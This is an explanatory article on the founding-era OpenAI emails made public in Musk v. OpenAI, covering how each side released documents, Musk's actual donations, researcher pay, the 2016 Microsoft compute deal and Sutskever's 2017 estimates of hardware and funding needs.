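# The founding-era OpenAI emails in Musk v. OpenAI: funding needs, control and selective publication

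## OpenAI, the lawsuit and how the documents became public

OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded it in December 2015 as a charity. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and make sure it benefited everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could take money from investors, and in February 2024 Musk sued, arguing that his former partners had betrayed the charity he had helped fund.

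The lawsuit and the public quarrel around it made public emails, text messages, call notes and private journal entries that the founders wrote between 2015 and 2018. Most of this material concerns how much money an AGI project would need and who would control it. Nearly all of it came out because Musk or OpenAI expected to benefit, so it helps to know who released a document, and why, before relying on it.

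### The people in the record

Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, when he proposed the laboratory to Musk by email in May 2015. Musk (2024) quotes the exchange in his first *Complaint*. By 2015 Musk already ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind had alarmed him. The two became co-chairs of OpenAI's board. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI, and Sutskever left a research post at Google to become chief scientist. In the 2017 talks Brockman and Sutskever often acted together, and jointly signed their most important letter to Musk and Altman. Altman became chief executive in 2019.

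Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others. OpenAI (2024) calls her a liaison between Musk and OpenAI in the post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk and Zilis (2024) state in their *Verified First Amended Complaint* that she had worked at OpenAI since 2016, giving strategic guidance. She later sat on OpenAI's board, then joined Musk's suit as a plaintiff, and she is the mother of four of his children, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *Musk vs. Altman*. Her texts and emails are valuable because she talked to everyone, but they are second-hand reports from someone with ties to both camps.

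Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, registered a company for him in September 2017 as a possible new home for OpenAI. Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, received copies of some of the correspondence. Andrej Karpathy was an OpenAI researcher until 2017, when Musk hired him for Tesla. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk had already borrowed OpenAI staff, including Karpathy, to work on Tesla's Autopilot. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 in connection with a grant.

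### The legal forms

The founders had several kinds of organisation to choose from, and they used the names loosely. OpenAI, Inc., which they set up in 2015, is a nonprofit, tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It has no owners, and its assets must serve its charitable purpose. In its certificate of incorporation, the founders ruled out "the private gain of any person" and "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its purposes. Such a charity may earn a profit, and may own a company that does, but it has no shareholders to whom it could distribute profits. Donors get no financial return, which limits how much most of them will give.

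A C corp is the ordinary American company. Shareholders own it, and their shares normally carry both a claim on profits and a vote on who sits on the board. This caused much of the founders' disagreement in 2017, because selling shares to raise money would also have settled who controlled the laboratory. A company's cap table lists who owns what share of it.

The founders also discussed a "B-corp", by which they meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Strictly speaking, a B Corp is a company with a certain private certification. According to notes that OpenAI published, Musk said on a call in September 2017 that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up.

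In 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a capped-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed maximum, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Musk and Zilis allege that OpenAI meant to set the maximum at 100 times the investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI has since replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit controls it and owns a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

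A few other terms recur in the emails. Compute, which drove the founders' forecasts upwards, is the processing hardware and machine time used to train and run AI systems. An initial coin offering (ICO), which OpenAI considered in January 2018, is a sale of digital tokens to raise money. A non-solicit agreement is a promise not to recruit an organisation's staff after leaving it. OpenAI says Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to sign one.

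### What Musk claimed and what OpenAI answered

Musk filed his first suit on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, against Altman, Brockman and various OpenAI entities. Sutskever was not a defendant. The first of the five claims was breach of contract. Musk alleged a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and would publish its technology openly except where safety weighed against it. He based the alleged agreement on several sources rather than a single signed contract. They included the certificate of incorporation and a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman set out a plan for the laboratory and Musk replied "Agree on all".

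Musk alleged that the breach occurred in 2023, when OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret and Microsoft built the model into its office software. He also contended that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only earlier technology. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that none of the claims could stand. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing. OpenAI (2025) stated in its answer in the later federal case that he gave no reason.

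On 5 August 2024 Musk filed a new suit in federal court. The *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) led with promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it, and added a claim under federal racketeering law. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman "intentionally courted and deceived" him into financing a charity and then stripped it of its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024). A contract claim required the old emails to show agreed terms, but the fraud claim required evidence of what Altman and Brockman were thinking while they reassured Musk, and the emails they had sent him were poor evidence of that.

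There was another reason to plead fraud. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that a donor who dislikes what a charity later does can generally only stop giving. The way around that rule is to show that the charity lied when the gift was made.

Musk expanded the case on 14 November 2024, adding Zilis and his AI company, xAI, as plaintiffs. He also added Microsoft as a defendant, along with Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had given money to OpenAI and sat on its board. Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) counted 26 claims over 107 pages, up from 15 claims over 83 pages in August. Several of the new claims were antitrust claims, based partly on the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had made investors promise not to fund rivals such as xAI.

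On 9 April 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to a single count, breach of charitable trust, which alleged that it had diverted a charity's assets from their charitable purpose. OpenAI denied the claim and gave an account of the founding that opposed Musk's. According to OpenAI, all the main founders, including Musk, agreed in 2017 that the laboratory needed a for-profit company, but the others refused to let him control it or to fold it into Tesla. It said that he then quit and did not object when OpenAI formed the capped-profit company.

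The two counterclaims concerned an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI's board on 10 February 2025 on behalf of a group of investors that included xAI. OpenAI called the offer a sham, meant to unsettle its investors and complicate its restructuring. It sued Musk and xAI for unfair competition and for tortious interference, meaning wrongful disruption of its dealings with investors, staff and customers. In support, it pointed out that the letter contained no proof of financing and that one backer had admitted to committing only $5 million. OpenAI wanted damages and a court order against further interference. It nevertheless opened the counterclaims with several pages on 2015 to 2018, which quoted heavily from the founders' emails.

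In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), and jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April. Roytburg reported that by then Musk was seeking more than $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the for-profit conversion. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing (the statute of limitations), and the court has since affirmed the verdict, according to OpenAI.

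### The releases

Musk was the first to publish founding emails. His complaint of February 2024 quoted several of them and attached the June 2015 exchange as an exhibit (a document filed with a court paper or shown at trial as evidence). Five days later OpenAI (2024) replied with a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which included the source emails for four of its quotations and said OpenAI would move to dismiss all of Musk's claims.

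A much larger batch came out that November, with the amended complaint that Musk and Zilis filed on the 14th. The complaint incorporates every exhibit to a declaration by their lawyer, Marc Toberoff, "filed concurrently herewith", and cites the exhibits by number. Exhibit 1 is Altman's email of May 2015. Exhibit 20 is Musk's request, in March 2019, that Altman make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The emails could easily be misattributed to a motion of 29 November, in which Musk and Zilis (2024) rely on the amended complaint for their facts. They sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring until the case was over. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in March 2025.

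OpenAI answered on 13 December 2024 with a dated timeline. The timeline included the emails, text messages between Brockman and Zilis, and the registration record of the company Birchall had set up.

After that, the important releases came through the court. In early January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions (sworn testimony before trial) that Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others had given in 2025 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The newly unsealed filings also included Brockman's journal, the private notes that both sides have quoted ever since (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*). OpenAI published its own, longer extracts on 16 January. The trial exhibits came out piece by piece from the end of April, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed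 so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists them.

| Date | Who published | Kind of document | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Musk, in the state complaint | Quotations from emails; one email exchange as an exhibit | To show a "Founding Agreement" |
| 5 March 2024 | OpenAI, in a post | Emails of 2015–2018 | To answer the state suit in public |
| 14 November 2024 | Musk and Zilis, with the amended federal complaint | Emails of 2015–2019; incorporation and charity papers | To support the enlarged case, including fraud |
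| 13 December 2024 | OpenAI, in a post | Emails, text messages, a company registration | To show that Musk had wanted a for-profit, while he was asking for an injunction |
| Early January 2026 | The court, by unsealing filings, as Heath reported | Depositions, Brockman's journal, messages | Evidence in the dispute over whether to hold a trial |
| 16 January 2026 | OpenAI, in a post | Longer extracts from the journal and from call notes of 2017 | To dispute Musk's quotations from them |
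| Late April and May 2026 | Both sides at trial; The Verge keeps a list | Emails, photographs, corporate documents | To persuade the jury |

### From a private mailbox to the public

The 2024 releases relied on little more than the senders' and recipients' own copies of the emails, which any of them could publish. Musk and his lawyers chose which emails to cite in his complaints, mostly ones he had written or received, and OpenAI chose which to include in its posts. Both sides have published the exchange of 20 September 2017, in which Musk broke off the negotiations, each time deciding where the quotation began and ended. Musk quoted it in February 2024 and filed it as Exhibit 13 that November. OpenAI printed the thread that December and quoted it again in its answer of April 2025.

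Musk could get Brockman's private journal only through discovery, the pre-trial stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The opponent decides what to ask for, the holder's lawyers decide what fits the request, and a judge settles disputes. OpenAI was wary of the process from the start. Fortune (2024) reported that March that Altman feared the first suit was a ruse to get at OpenAI's technology. OpenAI also asked the court to police Musk's demands for documents. In its counterclaims, OpenAI alleged that Musk's personal lawyer had pressed it for internal papers in 2023, before any lawsuit, while Musk was quietly building xAI. It also alleged that Ron Baron, an investor behind the $97 billion offer, had suggested on television that the bid was meant to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. These are an opponent's accusations, and OpenAI quoted only those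 two fragments of what Baron said.

A document that one side gives the other in discovery is not yet public. It usually becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing, though a party can ask the judge to keep it under seal. Brockman's private journal entry of 6 November 2017 became public this way. OpenAI handed it over in discovery, and Musk's lawyers quoted a few lines in a filing, citing it as Exhibit 43. The court unsealed the material, and Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the journal in her order sending the case to trial. The day after that order, OpenAI published a longer but still incomplete version of the entry.

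OpenAI alone decided which names and passages to redact in its December 2024 post, but a party that wants to redact a passage in a court filing normally has to give the judge a reason.

At trial the lawyers choose which documents to offer, the other side may object, and the judge decides what the jury sees. On 30 April 2026 Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the door to wide-ranging evidence about the $97 billion offer, as Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

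Reporters make a further selection from the documents that become public. Heath read thousands of pages and picked out about twenty items. Reporters can choose only from what the parties attached to a filing or offered at trial. Other documents that OpenAI or Musk produced in discovery generally stay in the lawyers' files.

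## Money promised and money received, 2015 to 2017

Altman asked Musk for money in October 2015, two months before OpenAI existed. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* paraphrases the email, which became trial exhibit 7. Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether he could give another $30 million over the next five years. It is not certain that the whole $100 million was to come from Musk, because OpenAI has since described that sum as the total that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise. Altman hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down" within a week, and expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own laboratory, Facebook AI Research.

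In the reply that Field quotes, Musk discussed governance rather than the amount. He called it "critical" because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. Altman had already offered him a safeguard of sorts, a "Safety Board" with the two of them as its first members. The board would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous.

### The legal form

Altman's first pitch, in May 2015, was for "some sort of nonprofit" that would hold the technology for the world while the people building it earned "startup-like compensation". By June he planned to combine the two by giving the researchers equity in Y Combinator. Its value had nothing to do with what they built, so they would have less reason to put profit ahead of safety. Musk replied "Agree on all" to Altman's points, including this one.

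On 20 November, Altman sent Musk a legal plan (exhibit 25). The laboratory would be "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders, and the board would have to consent before anyone released technology that threatened humanity's safety. Musk answered within two hours. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, though supported by it. He also thought the structure was not "optimal", because paying staff a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would confuse their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote, without explaining how the company and the nonprofit would divide the work.

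In exhibit 12 Musk instead proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity and nothing else. He still wanted it to earn more than it spent at some point, but any surplus "would just flow to cash reserves". Field dates this exchange only to November 2015, but it probably came about two days after the C corp email. Musk opened it by describing a "great call with Greg", and on 22 November Brockman sent him an email headed "follow up from call". The pay scheme in exhibit 12, cash that staff could convert into Y Combinator or SpaceX stock, also matches what Musk wrote to Brockman that evening.

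The order matters because OpenAI quoted the C corp sentence in its 2025 counterclaims as evidence that Musk had doubts about a nonprofit from the beginning. He did have doubts, but the fault he named was the mixture of Y Combinator stock and charity pay. If the dating above is right, he dropped the C corp idea within days. He then agreed to fund a plain charity, which the founders incorporated on 8 December. The same day he drafted an opening for the public announcement (exhibit 14) that described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

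His objection to the stock had less effect. Staff could still take part of their pay in Y Combinator shares the following February.

### The billion-dollar commitment

Brockman emailed a draft of the announcement on 22 November. Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and that they should say they were starting with "a $1B funding commitment". "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

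Musk was giving advice about publicity and privately offering a guarantee. When OpenAI launched on 11 December, it announced that its donors together had "committed $1 billion". Later accounts attribute that promise to Musk alone. OpenAI alleged in its counterclaims that he "pledged $1 billion in donations", and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes the launch announcement in much the same way. The email supports a narrower claim, that he promised to make up any shortfall. That promise was still very large. Other donors gave roughly $95 million up to 2020, so on a literal reading Musk owed about $905 million, and he paid about 4% of it. However, the email set no deadline or payment schedule.

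At trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk about his contributions. The courtroom update *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) records Musk's concession that he had spoken of committing that much. Musk said he gave less because he lost faith in the mission, and that he had also contributed his reputation and OpenAI's name. After the judge told him to answer the question, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

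### What Musk and the other donors gave

In March 2023 Musk posted that he was confused about how a nonprofit "to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion (Fortune, 2023). A year later OpenAI put his donations at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers put his donations at approximately $38 million in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, in an account of facts she described as undisputed unless otherwise noted. The Republic, a newspaper, reported $40 million and four Tesla cars.

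All of these figures except the $100 million are compatible. OpenAI's 2024 post gave a maximum for Musk's contributions and a minimum for those of other donors. In its motion to win the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) used its tax filings to put total contributions between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million. Subtracting Musk's $38 million leaves about $95 million, which agrees with the post's "more than $90M" from other donors. The newspaper's $40 million looks like a rounding of Musk's $38 million.

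None of the later figures supports Musk's $100 million. His post was about money he had "donated", which excludes the value of his reputation and ideas, though that may have been great. In October 2022 he had made a similar claim privately, texting Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding" (exhibit 296). Seed, A and B are successive investment rounds in a start-up, and a charity has no such rounds. Musk supplied under 30% of the donations recorded in the tax filings up to 2020. He was more important at the beginning. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* calls him OpenAI's biggest financial backer at the time of the 2017 negotiations.

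According to Gonzalez Rogers, the $38 million consisted of $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, about $25 million remains, which is five quarterly payments rather than the eight that two full years would have brought. Musk withheld the payment due in August 2017, during the quarrel over control, so five payments would fit a start in the second quarter of 2016. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported that Musk's wealth manager, Birchall, went through a summary at trial of about 60 donations that he said Musk had directed. Most of them may have been monthly rent, since September 2016 to September 2020 is 49 months.

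Musk paid just under $10 million of the rent after he left the board in February 2018, so Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) is wrong to place the whole $38 million before his departure. He had given about $28 million when he left, less than 3% of the $1 billion announced.

For the trial, the two sides agreed on a list of undisputed facts, exhibit 1293, which includes sums raised and donated. Musk had offered Model 3s to Sutskever, Brockman and others in July 2017 as thanks for their work, and the list treats four Teslas as a donation to OpenAI. Lopatto and Robertson noted that this contradicted Musk's testimony of the same day. The disagreement hardly affects the totals, because four cars cannot explain a gap of several million dollars.

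A larger dispute arose over how the money reached OpenAI. Musk first gave to YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. It acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, receiving tax-deductible gifts on OpenAI's behalf until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise where it should go. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI argued on this basis that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and so could not sue over how it used the money. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI had counted the money as coming "from Elon". Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial and observed that nobody had identified a case in which YC.org or the funds failed to pass his money on.

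The same arrangement makes lists of OpenAI's other donors hard to read. The courtroom update *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* names the major ones:

- the Aphorism Foundation, which is Reid Hoffman's
- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz
- Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve
- Amazon Web Services
- Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried
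- Fidelity Charitable

Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds, so some of the money given in its name could have come from Musk. OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, against a goal of $100 million.

### What researchers cost

In his draft announcement, Musk had warned that the pay would be "low compared to what others will offer". Three days later, on launch day, Altman emailed him that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in the new laboratory "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering.

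Brockman described the outcome in an email to Musk on 21 February 2016. The founding team had originally been offered $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI added $100,000 to every salary and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. New recruits would get $175,000 plus an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. The actual bonus would depend on a performance review and could range from nothing to well over $125,000.

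Brockman also listed what competitors were paying. His figures are second-hand, and several of them mix cash with stock.

| Who | Pay per year, as Brockman reported it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000 salary, plus 0.25% of Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI, new offers | $175,000 salary, plus a $125,000 bonus |
| John Schulman, offer from DeepMind | $250,000, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
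| Wojciech Zaremba, verbal offer from Facebook's laboratory | About $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch, at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow, at Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Apple, offers to researchers | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |

The option to take stock made OpenAI's offer look better than the cash figure alone. Brockman assumed staff could not sell Y Combinator shares for eight years, and discounted their value by 20% for each year of waiting. After eight discounts, a dollar of future stock is worth about 17 cents today, so a $125,000 bonus would buy shares worth roughly $750,000 after eight years. Brockman liked how that number sounded but admitted the stock was hard to value.

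Brockman was unsure how long the flat pay scale could last. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Goodfellow, whom Brockman ranked among the two best scientists OpenAI did not yet have, wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. Brockman asked whether to hold firm on pay. Musk replied the next day, "Let's go higher," adding that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

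OpenAI's early payroll required far less than a billion dollars. Its ten founding staff, at $275,000 each, cost $2.75 million a year in salaries, and Musk's $5 million a quarter could have paid more than 60 people at the standard $300,000. The billion-dollar figure had been meant to make OpenAI look credible beside Google and Facebook.

### The Microsoft deal

Computers were the other big expense, and OpenAI tried to get them cheaply. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer. Huang promised OpenAI one of the first (exhibit 70).

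Altman negotiated a larger deal with Microsoft and sent Musk the terms on 16 September 2016. Over three years, OpenAI would get compute with a list price of $60 million on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would owe the difference at the end. In return, OpenAI would test Microsoft's software, including its deep-learning toolkit CNTK, give feedback, and "evangelize" those products to other researchers and developers. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would announce the partnership at a Microsoft event, and the two organisations would put out joint publicity.

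Musk wrote back half an hour later that the terms made him "feel nauseous". He did not object to Microsoft's help or to people knowing about it. He would accept donated spare computing time if OpenAI signed no contract, did no promotion and could leave at any time. Altman replied that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion clause. He explained the contract by saying that the founders had originally wanted only donated time, "but the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". Musk replied, "No certainty either way. No contract."

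Four days later Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, brought him a revised offer. Microsoft would do the agreement "for a full $50m", with no evangelising. It now asked only for a "good faith effort at OpenAI's sole discretion", and either side could end the agreement at any time. Musk accepted on condition that Microsoft did not use the deal in "active messaging". He wrote that not looking like Microsoft's "marketing bitch" would be worth more than $50 million to him.

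Teller's "$50m" could refer to the discount in the first version of the deal, which offered $60 million of compute for $10 million. In that case, Microsoft may have kept the same financial terms. It could also mean $50 million of compute, and Teller did not mention whether OpenAI would still pay anything. If he meant the discount, it was worth more at list prices than all the cash Musk ever gave.

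The revised deal may still have included some publicity for Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Microsoft supplied discounted computing in 2016 "in exchange for being named as a sponsor". But the exhibit she cited appears to be a Microsoft slide deck from August, a month before Musk objected, so it may describe the earlier terms. OpenAI clearly gave up the guaranteed capacity its researchers had asked for, since Microsoft could now switch off the machines whenever it chose.

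## How much the founders thought they would need

In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that powerful ideas came from top people. Large clusters of machines were "very worth getting" but "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. On that view, OpenAI mainly needed money for salaries.

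By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind, and the founders began to talk about billions of dollars. He explained why in two memos dated 12 June and 12 July 2017. OpenAI published both in December 2024, along with the 2016 email, to show that its research had outgrown what a charity could raise.

### Why hardware set the limit

The June memo began with two uses of computing power: running many experiments at once and running one big experiment quickly. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He argued that a large cluster had previously helped only with running many experiments, because researchers could not spread a single experiment across many machines. A university laboratory could therefore compete with Google, whose only advantage was the number of experiments it could run.

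Several research groups had recently worked out how to run one experiment on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks) and hundreds of ordinary processors. An experiment could now be 100 times bigger than a single machine could manage and take about as long. The smallest cluster that would keep a laboratory competitive had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

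Sutskever's example was OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the researchers were still working on a simplified one-against-one version with very small neural networks. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, but did not say what they would cost. Musk answered the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

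The July memo, headed "The business of building AGI", applied the argument to the whole field. Sutskever wrote that neural networks were an old idea that had needed modern hardware to work, and that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He thought this had more to do with human psychology than with AI, because researchers cannot keep the details of a longer run in their heads and improve on them, and if a run is shorter, they train a bigger model.

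If a useful run always lasts about a week, the largest useful model is the largest one the hardware can train in a week. This is why he wrote that "hardware defines the surface of potential AI breakthroughs". The June memo links this limit to money, because once many GPUs could work on the same experiment, a laboratory could train larger models by buying more chips.

Sutskever thought progress would take new algorithms as well as hardware. He listed abilities that nobody knew how to build, such as using what a system has learned about one thing to learn another, or finding the underlying causes of what it observes. He compared computers to particle accelerators. Physics involves more than building accelerators, but physicists whose accelerator was too small would have "no shot" at understanding the universe. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware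 for week-long experiments.

This last step is the weakest in the argument. The successes of the previous five years suggest that neural networks had needed faster computers, but they don't show that other missing ideas will turn up once computers are fast enough. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, went further in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient", since the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He was arguing at the time for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and his case was stronger if hardware was more important.

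Sutskever also gave a timetable. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, thanks to new chips designed to do many calculations at once. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI if it ran the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments. Together, these estimates put AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

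If hardware became ten times faster four times over and prices stayed level, the same money would buy 10,000 times as much computing in 2021 as in 2017. With slower gains, the same computing would cost much more. Sutskever's other forecasts from that summer tended to be optimistic. In June he said OpenAI would master one-against-one Dota in a month, and it took two. In July he promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, by the end of August. Researchers were still struggling with them years later.

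### What the plan asked for

The July memo proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever estimated that the purchase would cost no more than $12 million and that running costs would be $5 million to $6 million over the next year. He wrote that hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially each year, but that there was "reason to believe" AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. He did not show how he reached that figure.

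His estimates of other laboratories' hardware explain why he was in a hurry. He thought Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, allowed each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. The expansion would have given OpenAI about as many GPUs as DeepMind had used for that one project. That was about 62 for each of the 80 staff planned for January 2018, up from 11 each in July.

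The memo also called for more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up. Sutskever gave no price for that advantage. He told Musk that the funding was the biggest part of the plan outside OpenAI's direct control. They met the next day, and Brockman summed up Musk's answer on GPUs in a text to Zilis: "said do what we need to do".

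The table also lists the later estimates. Some are budgets for the coming year, and others are guesses at the cost of the whole project. The easiest mistake to make with these documents is to quote one kind as the other.

| Date | Who | Estimate | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever | Ten times as many GPUs | Next one or two months | OpenAI's cluster |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | At most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run | Next year | Expansion from 600 to 5,000 GPUs |
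| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion | Until AGI | Hardware only |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | 55 staff, rising to 80, 120 and 200 | January 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Headcount |
| 28 August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, as summarised by Zilis | About $100 million | No date given | One data centre |
| 28 August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, as summarised by Zilis | $200 million to $1 billion | First round of fundraising | Capital for a new company |
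| 6 November 2017 | Brockman, in his journal | At most $150 million | 2018 | OpenAI's needs for the year, without a breakdown |
| 6 November 2017 | Brockman, in his journal | $10 billion | Eventually | Capital to be raised |
| January 2018 | OpenAI's founders, as OpenAI recounted in 2026 | $10 billion | Eventually | Target for the coin offering |
| 31 January 2018 | Karpathy | $250 million in 2016, perhaps $500 million a year by 2018 | Per year | DeepMind's operating costs, without compute |
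| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | 100 staff, rising to 300 and 900 | End of 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Headcount |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman | Enough money in hand | About two years | OpenAI, "even with aggressive growth" |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk | "Billions per year" | Immediately | What OpenAI needed to matter beside Google |

### From $18 million to a billion in six weeks

The figures jumped between July and August 2017. Zilis spoke to Brockman and Sutskever on the last weekend of August and sent Musk a summary, which became public with the amended complaint in 2024. Brockman and Sutskever's instinct was to raise "much more than $100M out of the gate", because they thought the data centre they needed would cost that much alone. Zilis suggested a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. The range is in her list of terms, so she may have chosen the exact figures herself.

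Sutskever's July hardware budget had been under $20 million, but it covered one year's expansion of an existing cluster, whereas a data centre would serve OpenAI for several years. The difference in scale is still large. In July he had budgeted at most about $2,700 for each extra GPU. At that price, $100 million would buy around 37,000 GPUs, about twice as many as he thought Facebook had, though the actual number would be lower because some of the money would go on the building, power and networking. In July, moreover, OpenAI was a charity asking its main donor for help, whereas by late August the founders were negotiating over a company that could sell shares.

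By November the negotiations had failed, and Brockman's estimate for the coming year had come down. In his journal entry of 6 November, as OpenAI published it, he wrote that "we need, upper bound, $150M for 2018" and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." He guessed that OpenAI would be in a "totally diff world" once its robot hand and its five-player Dota team had succeeded, presumably because donors or investors would then be easier to find. In this passage Brockman was working out what to tell Musk, so the figure may have been part of a negotiating position.

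In the same entry, Brockman recorded Musk's warning that when donors "see the $10B they're going to run to the hills". OpenAI's commentary says the founders had told Musk they would eventually need to raise $10 billion, and that he thought this was impossible. So in November 2017, the amount Brockman wanted for 2018 was at most 1.5% of what he expected OpenAI to need eventually.

Sutskever's $10 billion in July was a ceiling for hardware alone. The $10 billion of November and January was an amount to raise, which would also have to cover salaries and other costs. OpenAI has published nothing that shows how the hardware figure became the fundraising figure, and the founders may just have found a round number useful.

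### Staff, and the comparison with DeepMind

The headcount plans changed in a similar way. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted 120 people by January 2019 and 200 a year later. In January 2018 Brockman planned for 100 people at the end of 2018, 300 at the end of 2019 and 900 at the end of 2020. At the standard $300,000 per person a year, 900 people would cost $270 million annually, before any computing. Brockman also wanted custom AI hardware and a "massive AI data center" within the same three years, but did not put a price on either.

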